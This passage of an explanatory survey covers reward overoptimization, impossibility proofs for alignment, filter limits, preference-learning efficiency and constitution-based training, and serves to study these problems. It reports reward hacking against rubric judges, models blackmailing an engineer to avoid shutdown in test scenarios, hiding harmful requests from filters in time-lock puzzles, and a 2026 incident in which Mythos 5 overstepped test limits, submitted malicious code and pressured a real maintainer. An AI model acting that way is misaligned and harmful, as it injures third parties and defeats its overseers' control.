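The loss from optimizing a reward that omits a feature provably has no limit if that feature can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. A better optimization algorithm doesn't help.

Even a small reward for the wrong thing can do a lot of harm if the policy can collect it repeatedly. Suppose a dinner is worth 100 to Ruth, and she needs 100 days to save for it. The money has no value to her in itself, but the reward model gives 5 for each day she has it. Keeping the money then gives a reward of 5 a day, while repeatedly saving up for dinners gives about 1, so the assistant never books the dinner. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses examples like this and proves that slightly confusing a step's reward with the value of where it leads can cause severe misalignment.

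### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against those. The gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting language model, then fell.

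In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of data. They derive that with M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K). Roughly, the comparisons let the learner choose the best of m random replies, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. In the simplest form of the law, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

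The tests of the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 replies to choose from. The law fitted the highest gold reward at each data size well, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. In several tests, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, so it is less certain that the law contains a square root than that the reward grows slowly. The gold model's scores may also be easier to learn than people's preferences.

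Many companies now use a language model to judge answers against a checklist for each question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. Ignoring a random part of the checklist at each training step reduced that fall to about 16 points. A constant bias in the stronger judge couldn't explain why its score fell while the training judge's rose, but a bias that changes with the policy could.

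Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the judge, GPT-4o mini, makes mistakes more often as the policy learns. Every 25 steps, they examined the checklist items that GPT-4o mini had newly credited. In medicine, the weighted share of these items that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. An error rate measured before training would therefore have been far too low.

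With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the checklist left things out. Judges who used it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Labelling the policy's own outputs

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on what the policy now produces, which is a very efficient way to find the mistakes it exploits. Ruth would need to judge 2,995 random dinner plans to have a 95% chance of seeing one with closed restaurants, but only three if the assistant chose each plan from 1,000 drafts. A neural network would need more examples than that to recognize such plans in general.

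*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) supports this approach for linear rewards. Under certain conditions, comparing behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a reference policy achieves the same regret bounds, up to constants, as earlier methods that search for the most informative pairs.

After each correction, the policy changes again and may move towards another mistake, so Ruth may need to keep providing labels. If the reward model has ten blind spots and the policy finds them one at a time, she has to give labels in ten rounds, with retraining after each. Stronger optimization also uncovers rarer mistakes. An assistant that drafted a million plans would often find a flaw that occurs once in a million, and ruling out such a flaw in advance would take about three million random labels.

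In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds of training, but so did the improvement from each round. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

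A cheaper option is to reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this significantly improved summaries and chatbot replies. But reweighting can't correct mistakes about kinds of output missing from the old data. For example, if one in a thousand dinner plans includes a closed restaurant, a random sample of a thousand plans has a 37% chance of containing no such plan.

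Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can also make an incomplete proxy safe. At each update, the person tells the system to optimize the features that matter most then. Every step improves the true value as long as the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between updates. A faster system therefore needs more frequent human feedback. The feedback also has to be right. New labels wouldn't help Ruth with an assistant that hides its booking errors, because she would give its failures high ratings in every round.

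## Proofs that aligning AI with people is intractable in general

Most of the limits so far apply to a particular kind of question, data or behavioural model. Several recent papers claim more broadly that aligning AI with people is intractable whatever the method. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, for example, argues that no RLHF system can represent diverse values and withstand attacks while using only polynomial amounts of data and computing time. Such theorems can be correct without supporting the conclusions people draw from them, because they often cover far more systems and tasks than anyone needs to handle.

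### Agreement from different starting points

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. Suppose Ruth and the assistant are rating a holiday plan from 0 to 1. The right rating depends on the state of the world, which includes her tastes, and there are D possible states. Ruth and the assistant each have a prior (a starting probability for every state) and private information that may rule out some states. They take turns stating the rating they expect, and the listener rules out any state in which the speaker would have said something else. They agree once their expectations differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. In the general version, N people and AI systems have to agree on M such tasks.

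For this kind of conversation, Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two agents who share a prior need only O(1/(δε²)) messages, whatever the size of D. Suppose the assistant hears Ruth's estimate, updates its own and still differs from her by more than ε with probability at least δ. Because they share a prior, its new estimates average to the one she stated but vary around it, so the average square of its estimates is at least δε² higher than that of hers. If her next estimate differs from the assistant's by as much, the average square rises by at least δε² again. Since no estimate exceeds 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times, which is 1,000 if ε and δ are both 0.1.

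Nayebi drops the shared prior, which assistance games take for granted, and gives this upper bound on the number of messages:

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. An agent can't distinguish more than D states, so it can learn at most D − 1 new distinctions, and Nayebi allows on the order of N messages for each. For N agents, this comes to about N²D messages per task. The other term is the number of messages the agents then need, using Aaronson's method, until every pair agrees on every task.

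For two agents and one task, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives the simpler form O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)). If 50 yes/no facts affect how good the holiday is, D is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so the lack of a shared prior accounts for nearly all the messages. Ignoring constants, the conversation would take 36 million years at one message per second, compared with 17 minutes if Ruth and the assistant shared a prior.

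The proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon learn something new from a message, but this can fail. Suppose neither Ruth nor the assistant has any private information, but she starts 90% sure that the hotel is quiet and the assistant starts only 10% sure. They can repeat these figures forever without ruling out any state. In such cases they never agree, and the upper bound doesn't hold.

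In other cases, the bound may be far too high. Nayebi's lower bound for all methods of communication is Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, which doesn't contain D. For Ruth and the assistant, it comes to about 13 bits. A lower bound that grows with D applies only to conversations in which the agents first build a common prior in one particular way, and in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs by more than a fixed factor.

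The assistant could also adopt Ruth's estimate, which takes one message. That would discard anything it knows that she doesn't, such as that the hotel has closed. But it shows that much of the difficulty comes from requiring the assistant to start from its own prior and change its estimate only in response to evidence. Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment, since the assistant could have talked Ruth into something false.

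### Too many values

Nayebi concludes from the lower bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so it is astronomical only if M is, such as when there is a separate objective for each of the 2⁵⁰ states. If the value of a holiday is a weighted sum of the 50 facts, 50 weights determine its value in every state. Nisan and Segal's theorem about dividing goods has the same limitation, because the need for exponential communication disappears when people's values have enough structure.

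The largest figures are for agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's expectations by sampling. Nayebi's bound on their running time is exponential in D. Even for two agents who share a prior and only need to agree to within 0.5 half the time, the bound is 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros steps. Agreement this loose is easy to reach on its own, since an assistant that always said 0.5 would be within 0.5 of whatever Ruth said. But the figure is again an upper bound, and it is for a method that also has to make the conversation look roughly like one between perfect reasoners.

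Nayebi proves an exponential lower bound for this sampling method. In the hard case, two priors differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so the agents need on the order of eᴰ samples to tell them apart. With 50 states, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. However, any objective between 0 and 1 has almost the same expected value under both priors. The difference would matter only if a rare state were so catastrophic that this scale couldn't represent it properly.

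Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that random sampling will miss sufficiently rare states. A policy can exploit such a state only if the learned reward is wrong there and the policy can reach it. Nayebi's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the stronger claim, is to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

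### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe and highly capable AI is impossible for several independent reasons. Its best-supported result is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here, the proof is an input on which the policy does harm. A fast method for any coNP-complete problem would show that P = NP.

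The proof takes a logical formula with m yes/no variables and builds a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and harmfully when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and checking whether a formula is true for all inputs is a standard coNP-complete problem. The result applies to any class of policies flexible enough to compute every such formula.

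Yao says that the theorem also rules out checking for an error rate of one in a billion, which society might demand of powerful systems. But the proof works only for error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables, meaning that not even one input may be unsafe. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only with 29 variables or fewer, and a computer can then try all the inputs, of which there are at most 537 million. With 30 or more variables, the theorem doesn't apply to that error rate. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that the testers can recognize harm and the tests resemble real use.

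Another of Yao's theorems states that safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning a randomly chosen network has no chance of being safe. Yao argues that because a small change to a network can shrink its safety margin, the margin can always fall below the required level. This doesn't follow, because a network that exceeds the required margin still exceeds it after a small enough change. In the paper's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

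Yao also assumes that exactly one function of m yes/no variables is safe, and calculates that it is one of 2^(2ᵐ) possible functions. The same calculation applies to any specific function. For example, only one function reports whether most of its inputs are "yes", but programmers can write it in a minute because they don't choose functions at random. The paper offers only informal sketches for two further claims, that safety rules contain too much information for any feasible network to store and that training for capability tends to undermine safety.

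### Filters

A company that can't be sure its model is safe can't always rely on screening the model's inputs and outputs instead. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For inputs, they hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long time to solve. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the result from an innocent prompt, but the model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request. For outputs, they prove that for some models and some standards of harm, no efficient filter works, even one that runs for longer than the model. Both results assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist.

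These theorems show that some model defeats the filters. Ball and colleagues built such a model for their proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone exploited them. They conclude that filters alone can't guarantee safety, which follows if we assume nothing about the model. But the theorems don't show that filters will fail on a particular model, especially one that its developers can inspect and train to refuse hidden requests. They also don't address how hard it is to learn what people want.

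Training usually makes harmful replies less likely without making them impossible. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call such training support-preserving, and prove that if harmful replies had a positive probability before it, they still do afterwards. This nearly restates the definition, and the remaining probability can be tiny.

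They then claim that any filter with a limited number of queries to the model leaves some minimum rate of harm. As stated, this can't be right, because a filter that replaces every reply with a refusal reduces the rate to zero. The claim can hold for filters that must pass on one of the model's replies, but the minimum may be negligible. If 1% of replies are harmful and the filter can recognize them, a filter that samples ten independent replies fails only when all ten are harmful, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

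In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the filters were much less reliable. For the largest model in the main comparison (120 billion parameters), the best filter reduced the rate of harmful replies to adversarial prompts from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret this as a plateau above zero, but the rate was still falling. They also labelled harm by keywords, without human judges. They say their results don't show that alignment is impossible.

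### Rice's theorem

Other arguments rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Suppose that some programs have a property and others lack it, and that the property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. Then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether an assistant ever deletes Ruth's files. For any other program Q, they could build an assistant that runs Q and then deletes her files. This assistant deletes the files if and only if Q eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

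In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes from this that no algorithm can certify the safety of every sufficiently general AI system. That is correct, but developers only need to certify the system they built, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. If Ruth's assistant can only send a booking to one of 20 restaurants, it can't delete her files, however complicated the program that chooses the restaurant.

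A checker can also be reliable without being complete if it approves only programs that come with a proof of safety and rejects all the others, including some that are safe. The theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) concerns these rejected safe programs. Rejecting a safe program may be a big loss, but it isn't dangerous in the way that approving an unsafe one is.

Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build only systems that are guaranteed to stop. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can then be verified in principle, but objects that the computation may be infeasible and that the result may no longer hold if the system rewrites itself. Both objections are reasonable. No algorithm can predict for every self-modifying system whether it will stay safe, but developers could again require a proof before each change, though this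 would block some harmless improvements.

Verifying current systems is still hard, though not because of Rice's theorem. Nobody has proved that a large language model is safe, and it is hard even to define safety precisely enough to prove it.

### Who chooses the worst case

Nayebi defends these results as a guide to what developers should avoid, arguing that anything inefficient even for ideal agents should not be tried with real ones, who may malfunction or refuse to cooperate. This is a good argument when the inefficiency comes from a lower bound, since real agents can hardly do better than ideal ones. But the figure of 36 million years came from an upper bound, which shows only that one method might be slow.

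Yao also argues that worst cases matter because capable systems may search for the rare inputs on which a safety measure fails. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that rare failures accumulate when a system is used at scale. At one failure per million requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily. Großmann acknowledges that worst-case theorems don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify, but considers them the right standard for anyone who promises a general guarantee.

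The main objection is that human wants have structure that the worst cases lack. Worst-case analysis is appropriate for a prompt filter, because an attacker can choose the prompt it has to judge, but nobody chose Ruth's tastes to make them hard to learn. She likes most fish restaurants for similar reasons, so her opinion of one is evidence about the others. A theorem about arbitrary objectives over 2⁵⁰ unrelated states is therefore weak evidence of how many questions she would have to answer, although it does show that a learner with no assumptions about her would need too many answers.

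| Result | Assumption that drives it | Assumption that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi: the upper bound on messages grows with D | The agents have different priors and must reconcile them | They share a prior |
| Nayebi: communication grows with M | Each objective needs separate agreement | A few features determine all the objectives |
| Nayebi: sampling takes time exponential in D | Agents can find rare states only by chance | Someone can identify the rare states that matter |
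| Yao: checking safety is coNP-complete | The checker must handle every policy and allow no unsafe input | The design comes with a proof, or a measurable error rate is acceptable |
| Ball and colleagues: some models defeat all efficient filters | The model is untrusted and can hide harm cryptographically | Developers can inspect the model and make it refuse hidden requests |
| Dutt and colleagues: some harm always remains | The filter must pass on one of the model's replies | The filter can refuse, and recognizes harmful replies |
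| Gumbau Mezquita: no algorithm can certify safety | The checker must be right about every program | Developers build one program that they can prove safe |

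## How many answers real systems use, and what prior knowledge replaces

Some of the bounds in earlier sections require billions of samples, but people have trained real systems with far fewer judgements. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons of short clips, which took less than an hour. They used about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game.

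In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings of four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but most of them follow from the others. Such a ranking contains at most log₂(9!) bits of information, or about 18.5. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The whole dataset therefore contained no more information than about 610,000 yes/no answers, and probably much less.

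Recent public datasets are of similar size. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets of 60,000 to 272,000 prompts. A language model does the judging in the smallest, UltraFeedback, so the dataset's size doesn't show how many questions people answered.

### Better-chosen comparisons

These counts show how many labels developers collected, which may be more than they needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of comparisons matters, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The baseline was offline RLHF, which collects all its comparisons before training, on replies from the starting model. An offline method can't adapt its exploration to what it has learned, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so it can waste labels.

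Their own method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 replies. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, and each predicts which reply in a pair would win. The method selects the pair on which these predictions vary most for comparison. This avoids pairs with an obvious winner and pairs that all the networks predict are tied. In one example, the least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

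This method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues measured success by how often a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's. The same reward model supplied all the training labels, so if it rated some bad replies too highly, a policy that learned to produce them would have counted as an improvement. Its simulated choices also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlike people's choices.

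Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons chosen by their method matching a billion offline ones. This is much less well supported than the tenfold saving, because it extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times as much data as they had. It also relies on a fitted formula in which both methods' win rates approach 100% as the data grow, so it could be far off if either levels off below that.

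Melikidze and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs of replies to compare. They had 30 open-weight models reply to the UltraFeedback prompts, and a language model judged the chosen pairs. They used the results to train a reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage-point improvement over the starting model on four chatbot benchmarks (averaged) and on a benchmark for reward models.

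| How the pair is chosen | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two replies that are probably good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good and one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's reply and a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Both methods that look for a large difference in quality produced a better chatbot with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

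For the chatbot, choosing the most uncertain comparison worked worse than choosing one at random, although a similar rule worked well for Asghari and colleagues. The difference may come from how the two systems use the answers. A reward model can apply what it learns from a close comparison to thousands of other replies. DPO learns directly from the two replies in the pair, so if both are good, it still learns to make one of them less likely. Melikidze and colleagues found that methods designed to find the best replies often compared two strong ones, which gave a weak training signal.

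The method in the last row of the table needs no judgements, because it assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters always writes a better reply than one with 0.6 billion. It produced the chatbot with the best average score, mostly because of one benchmark, but by far the worst reward model. So a chatbot can improve a lot from comparisons that contain no new information about what anyone wants. The training makes it more likely to write the kinds of good replies it could already write. A reward model has to distinguish between many kinds of replies, and always ranking the larger model's reply higher gives it little to learn from.

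### Counting what remains uncertain

Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers needed because a learner only has to resolve what it is still unsure about. If the assistant considers N descriptions of Ruth's taste equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ N bits. Resolving b bits of uncertainty takes at least b yes/no answers, by the same counting argument as for rankings.

If some descriptions are more likely than others, the average number of answers is at least the entropy:

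H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability of each description. Suppose half the people in Ruth's town share one common taste, and the other half are spread evenly over 512 rarer ones. The entropy is then 5.5 bits. The assistant can first ask a question that separates the common taste from the rest. For half of all people, it then needs no further questions. The others each need nine more, so the average is exactly 5.5.

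The prior saves the most questions for people with common tastes. A good questioner needs about log₂(1/p) answers for someone whose taste has prior probability p, which is one answer when p is 50% and about 20 when p is one in a million. If the assistant gives Ruth's true taste a probability of zero, no number of answers will identify it.

Mistakes raise the number of answers needed. If each answer is right only 73% of the time, as with a reward difference of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, it provides at most 0.16 bits. Finding Ruth's taste reliably would then take at least 34 answers on average instead of 5.5. Questions with predictable answers are also inefficient. If 99% of people would say yes to "do you want good food?", the answer provides only 0.08 bits on average, even if everyone is honest.

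An answer in ordinary language can provide much more than one bit. If one diner in 50 is allergic to shellfish, then "I'm allergic to shellfish" provides log₂ 50 bits, or about 5.6, and rules out every dinner with shellfish. To use this answer, the assistant has to know what shellfish are, which dishes contain them and how serious an allergy can be. A language model has already learned such things from text.

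That text also describes what people want, what annoys them and what they regret, so a pretrained model starts with a strong prior over human wants. A user's answers mainly select among a few plausible candidates, whereas the earlier worst-case bounds apply to learners that have to consider every possible preference. The model needed a vast amount of writing to learn this prior. The prior also doesn't resolve the ambiguities that behaviour leaves open, because what people write about their wants and mistakes is behaviour too.

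### Ten answers from one user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply this idea to individual users. They assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share:

r(reply) = w₁r₁(reply) + … + w_k r_k(reply)

One base reward might favour short replies and another technical detail. Once the system has the base rewards, it only has to learn the weights, which Shenfeld and colleagues infer from 10 answers. In tests with people, the resulting replies beat default GPT-4o's 67% of the time.

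Ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user, and fewer if the answers contain mistakes, so the method can't learn anyone's taste in detail. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 67% corresponds to an average reward difference of about 0.7. This is a real improvement, but people still preferred the default reply a third of the time.

The method also can't learn a preference that no combination of the base rewards can express. If Ruth dislikes replies that begin with a compliment, and none of the base rewards depends on compliments, the system will attribute her answers to something else, such as a preference for short replies. A free-form question could reveal the problem at once, if the system could use the answer.

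### Helping before the goal is known

In an assistance game, the assistant doesn't always need to ask what a person wants, because it can infer this while working on a task with them. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments with such games had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters and used small grid worlds with unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons. In its own game, the assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, since each of 400 positions can hold any of ten types of block.

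Identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take at least 1,329 yes/no answers, or almost four hours at ten seconds each. AssistanceZero avoids these questions by learning from what the person builds. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network predicts what the person will do next and which blocks would earn a reward. The search then looks for actions likely to help, given what is still uncertain.

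The assistant can start helping long before it knows what the finished house will look like. If someone has built three-quarters of a brick wall, the next block is probably brick, whatever they want the roof to look like. The person's actions can also provide more information than yes/no answers. Choosing one of ten blocks for one of 100 positions can provide up to about 10 bits, compared with at most one bit for a yes/no answer. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to complete their buildings.

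AssistanceZero doesn't guarantee the best plan, so its success is consistent with the finding that planning in assistance games is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that designing algorithms that provably learn to play these games optimally is an open problem. Finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

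The problem is hard partly because two players can get stuck with a bad convention. Suppose Ruth could tap the menu once for fish and twice for steak. If the assistant ignores her taps, she has no reason to tap, and if she never taps, it has no reason to pay attention. Neither can improve the result alone, although both would be better off if they changed together. A model that already understands human conventions avoids many of these failures, because Ruth can just say "fish".

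### Writing the principles down

Developers can also describe what they want in words and have a model work out what the description implies. The AI company Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed statement of how it intends its chatbot, Claude, to think and behave. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such principles do more than examples of good behaviour. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios that closely resembled the test, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's reward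 model worked even worse, probably because its ratings were unreliable in such situations.

They then produced new examples in which the model also explained its decisions in terms of ethics and values. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text reduced it to about 1%.

A quite different kind of data achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude wrote the examples, then revised each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. People mainly contributed the constitution, and Claude turned it into thousands of examples. This saves a lot of human labour, but if Claude misreads the constitution, the error can end up in all of the examples.

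Kutasov and colleagues also preferred the advice data because the model trained on it did better on both the test and separate audits of its behaviour, while a model trained directly on scenarios like the test did better only on the test. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and the best combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward.

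Researchers still disagree, even within Anthropic, about how far such training generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data improved the audit results, but that doesn't show that every similar intervention would, so both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that a model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

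### Whether learning values is still the hard part

If a model can learn so much from text about what people want, learning this may no longer be the main obstacle to alignment. Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He directed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers, including its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long warned that AI alignment would be very difficult.

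Barnett distinguishes between an AI that understands human values and a function that people can use to find the value of any outcome. An AI might understand our values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone might not help us. A usable function would be much more valuable, because a developer could in principle give it to another system as a goal. MIRI researchers had described specifying such a function as a major difficulty, because human values are complex. Barnett argues that GPT-4 already comes close to providing one, because it answers moral questions sensibly when asked. He says he isn't accusing MIRI of predicting that AI systems would fail to understand human values.

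Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about values, meaning to act on them, rather than getting it to understand them. One reason to expect this is that false beliefs lead an AI to make bad predictions, which training corrects. Nothing in the world corrects its goals in the same way, because a system that wants the wrong thing can predict human reactions just as accurately.

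The two sides also partly mean different things by "human values". Barnett's argument is about what people say they value when asked. Some of his critics mean what people would value if they knew much more and thought for much longer. GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can learn the first, but weak evidence about the second, since nobody has the correct answers to compare them with. A function that gives sensible answers about ordinary situations may still fail when a powerful optimizer searches for the outcome with the highest score, for the same reasons an overoptimized reward model fails.

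In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour simply generalizes, much as a person's would. He accepts that this doesn't show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is less optimistic in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are quite well aligned, but remains very worried about future ones.

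An incident in July 2026 gave direct evidence about how a model's judgements differ from its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's intended limits in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

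In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

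With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 pieces. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people.

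The result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The exception among the seven, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays, but this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

These findings support Yudkowsky's side on one point, since a model can answer a question about harm correctly and then do the harm anyway. They don't show that the models deliberately disregarded their correct answers. Mythos 5 often concluded from bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. In many other attacks, the models' written reasoning never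 mentioned possible harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, collecting more human answers to direct questions would help little, because the models already answered those questions correctly.
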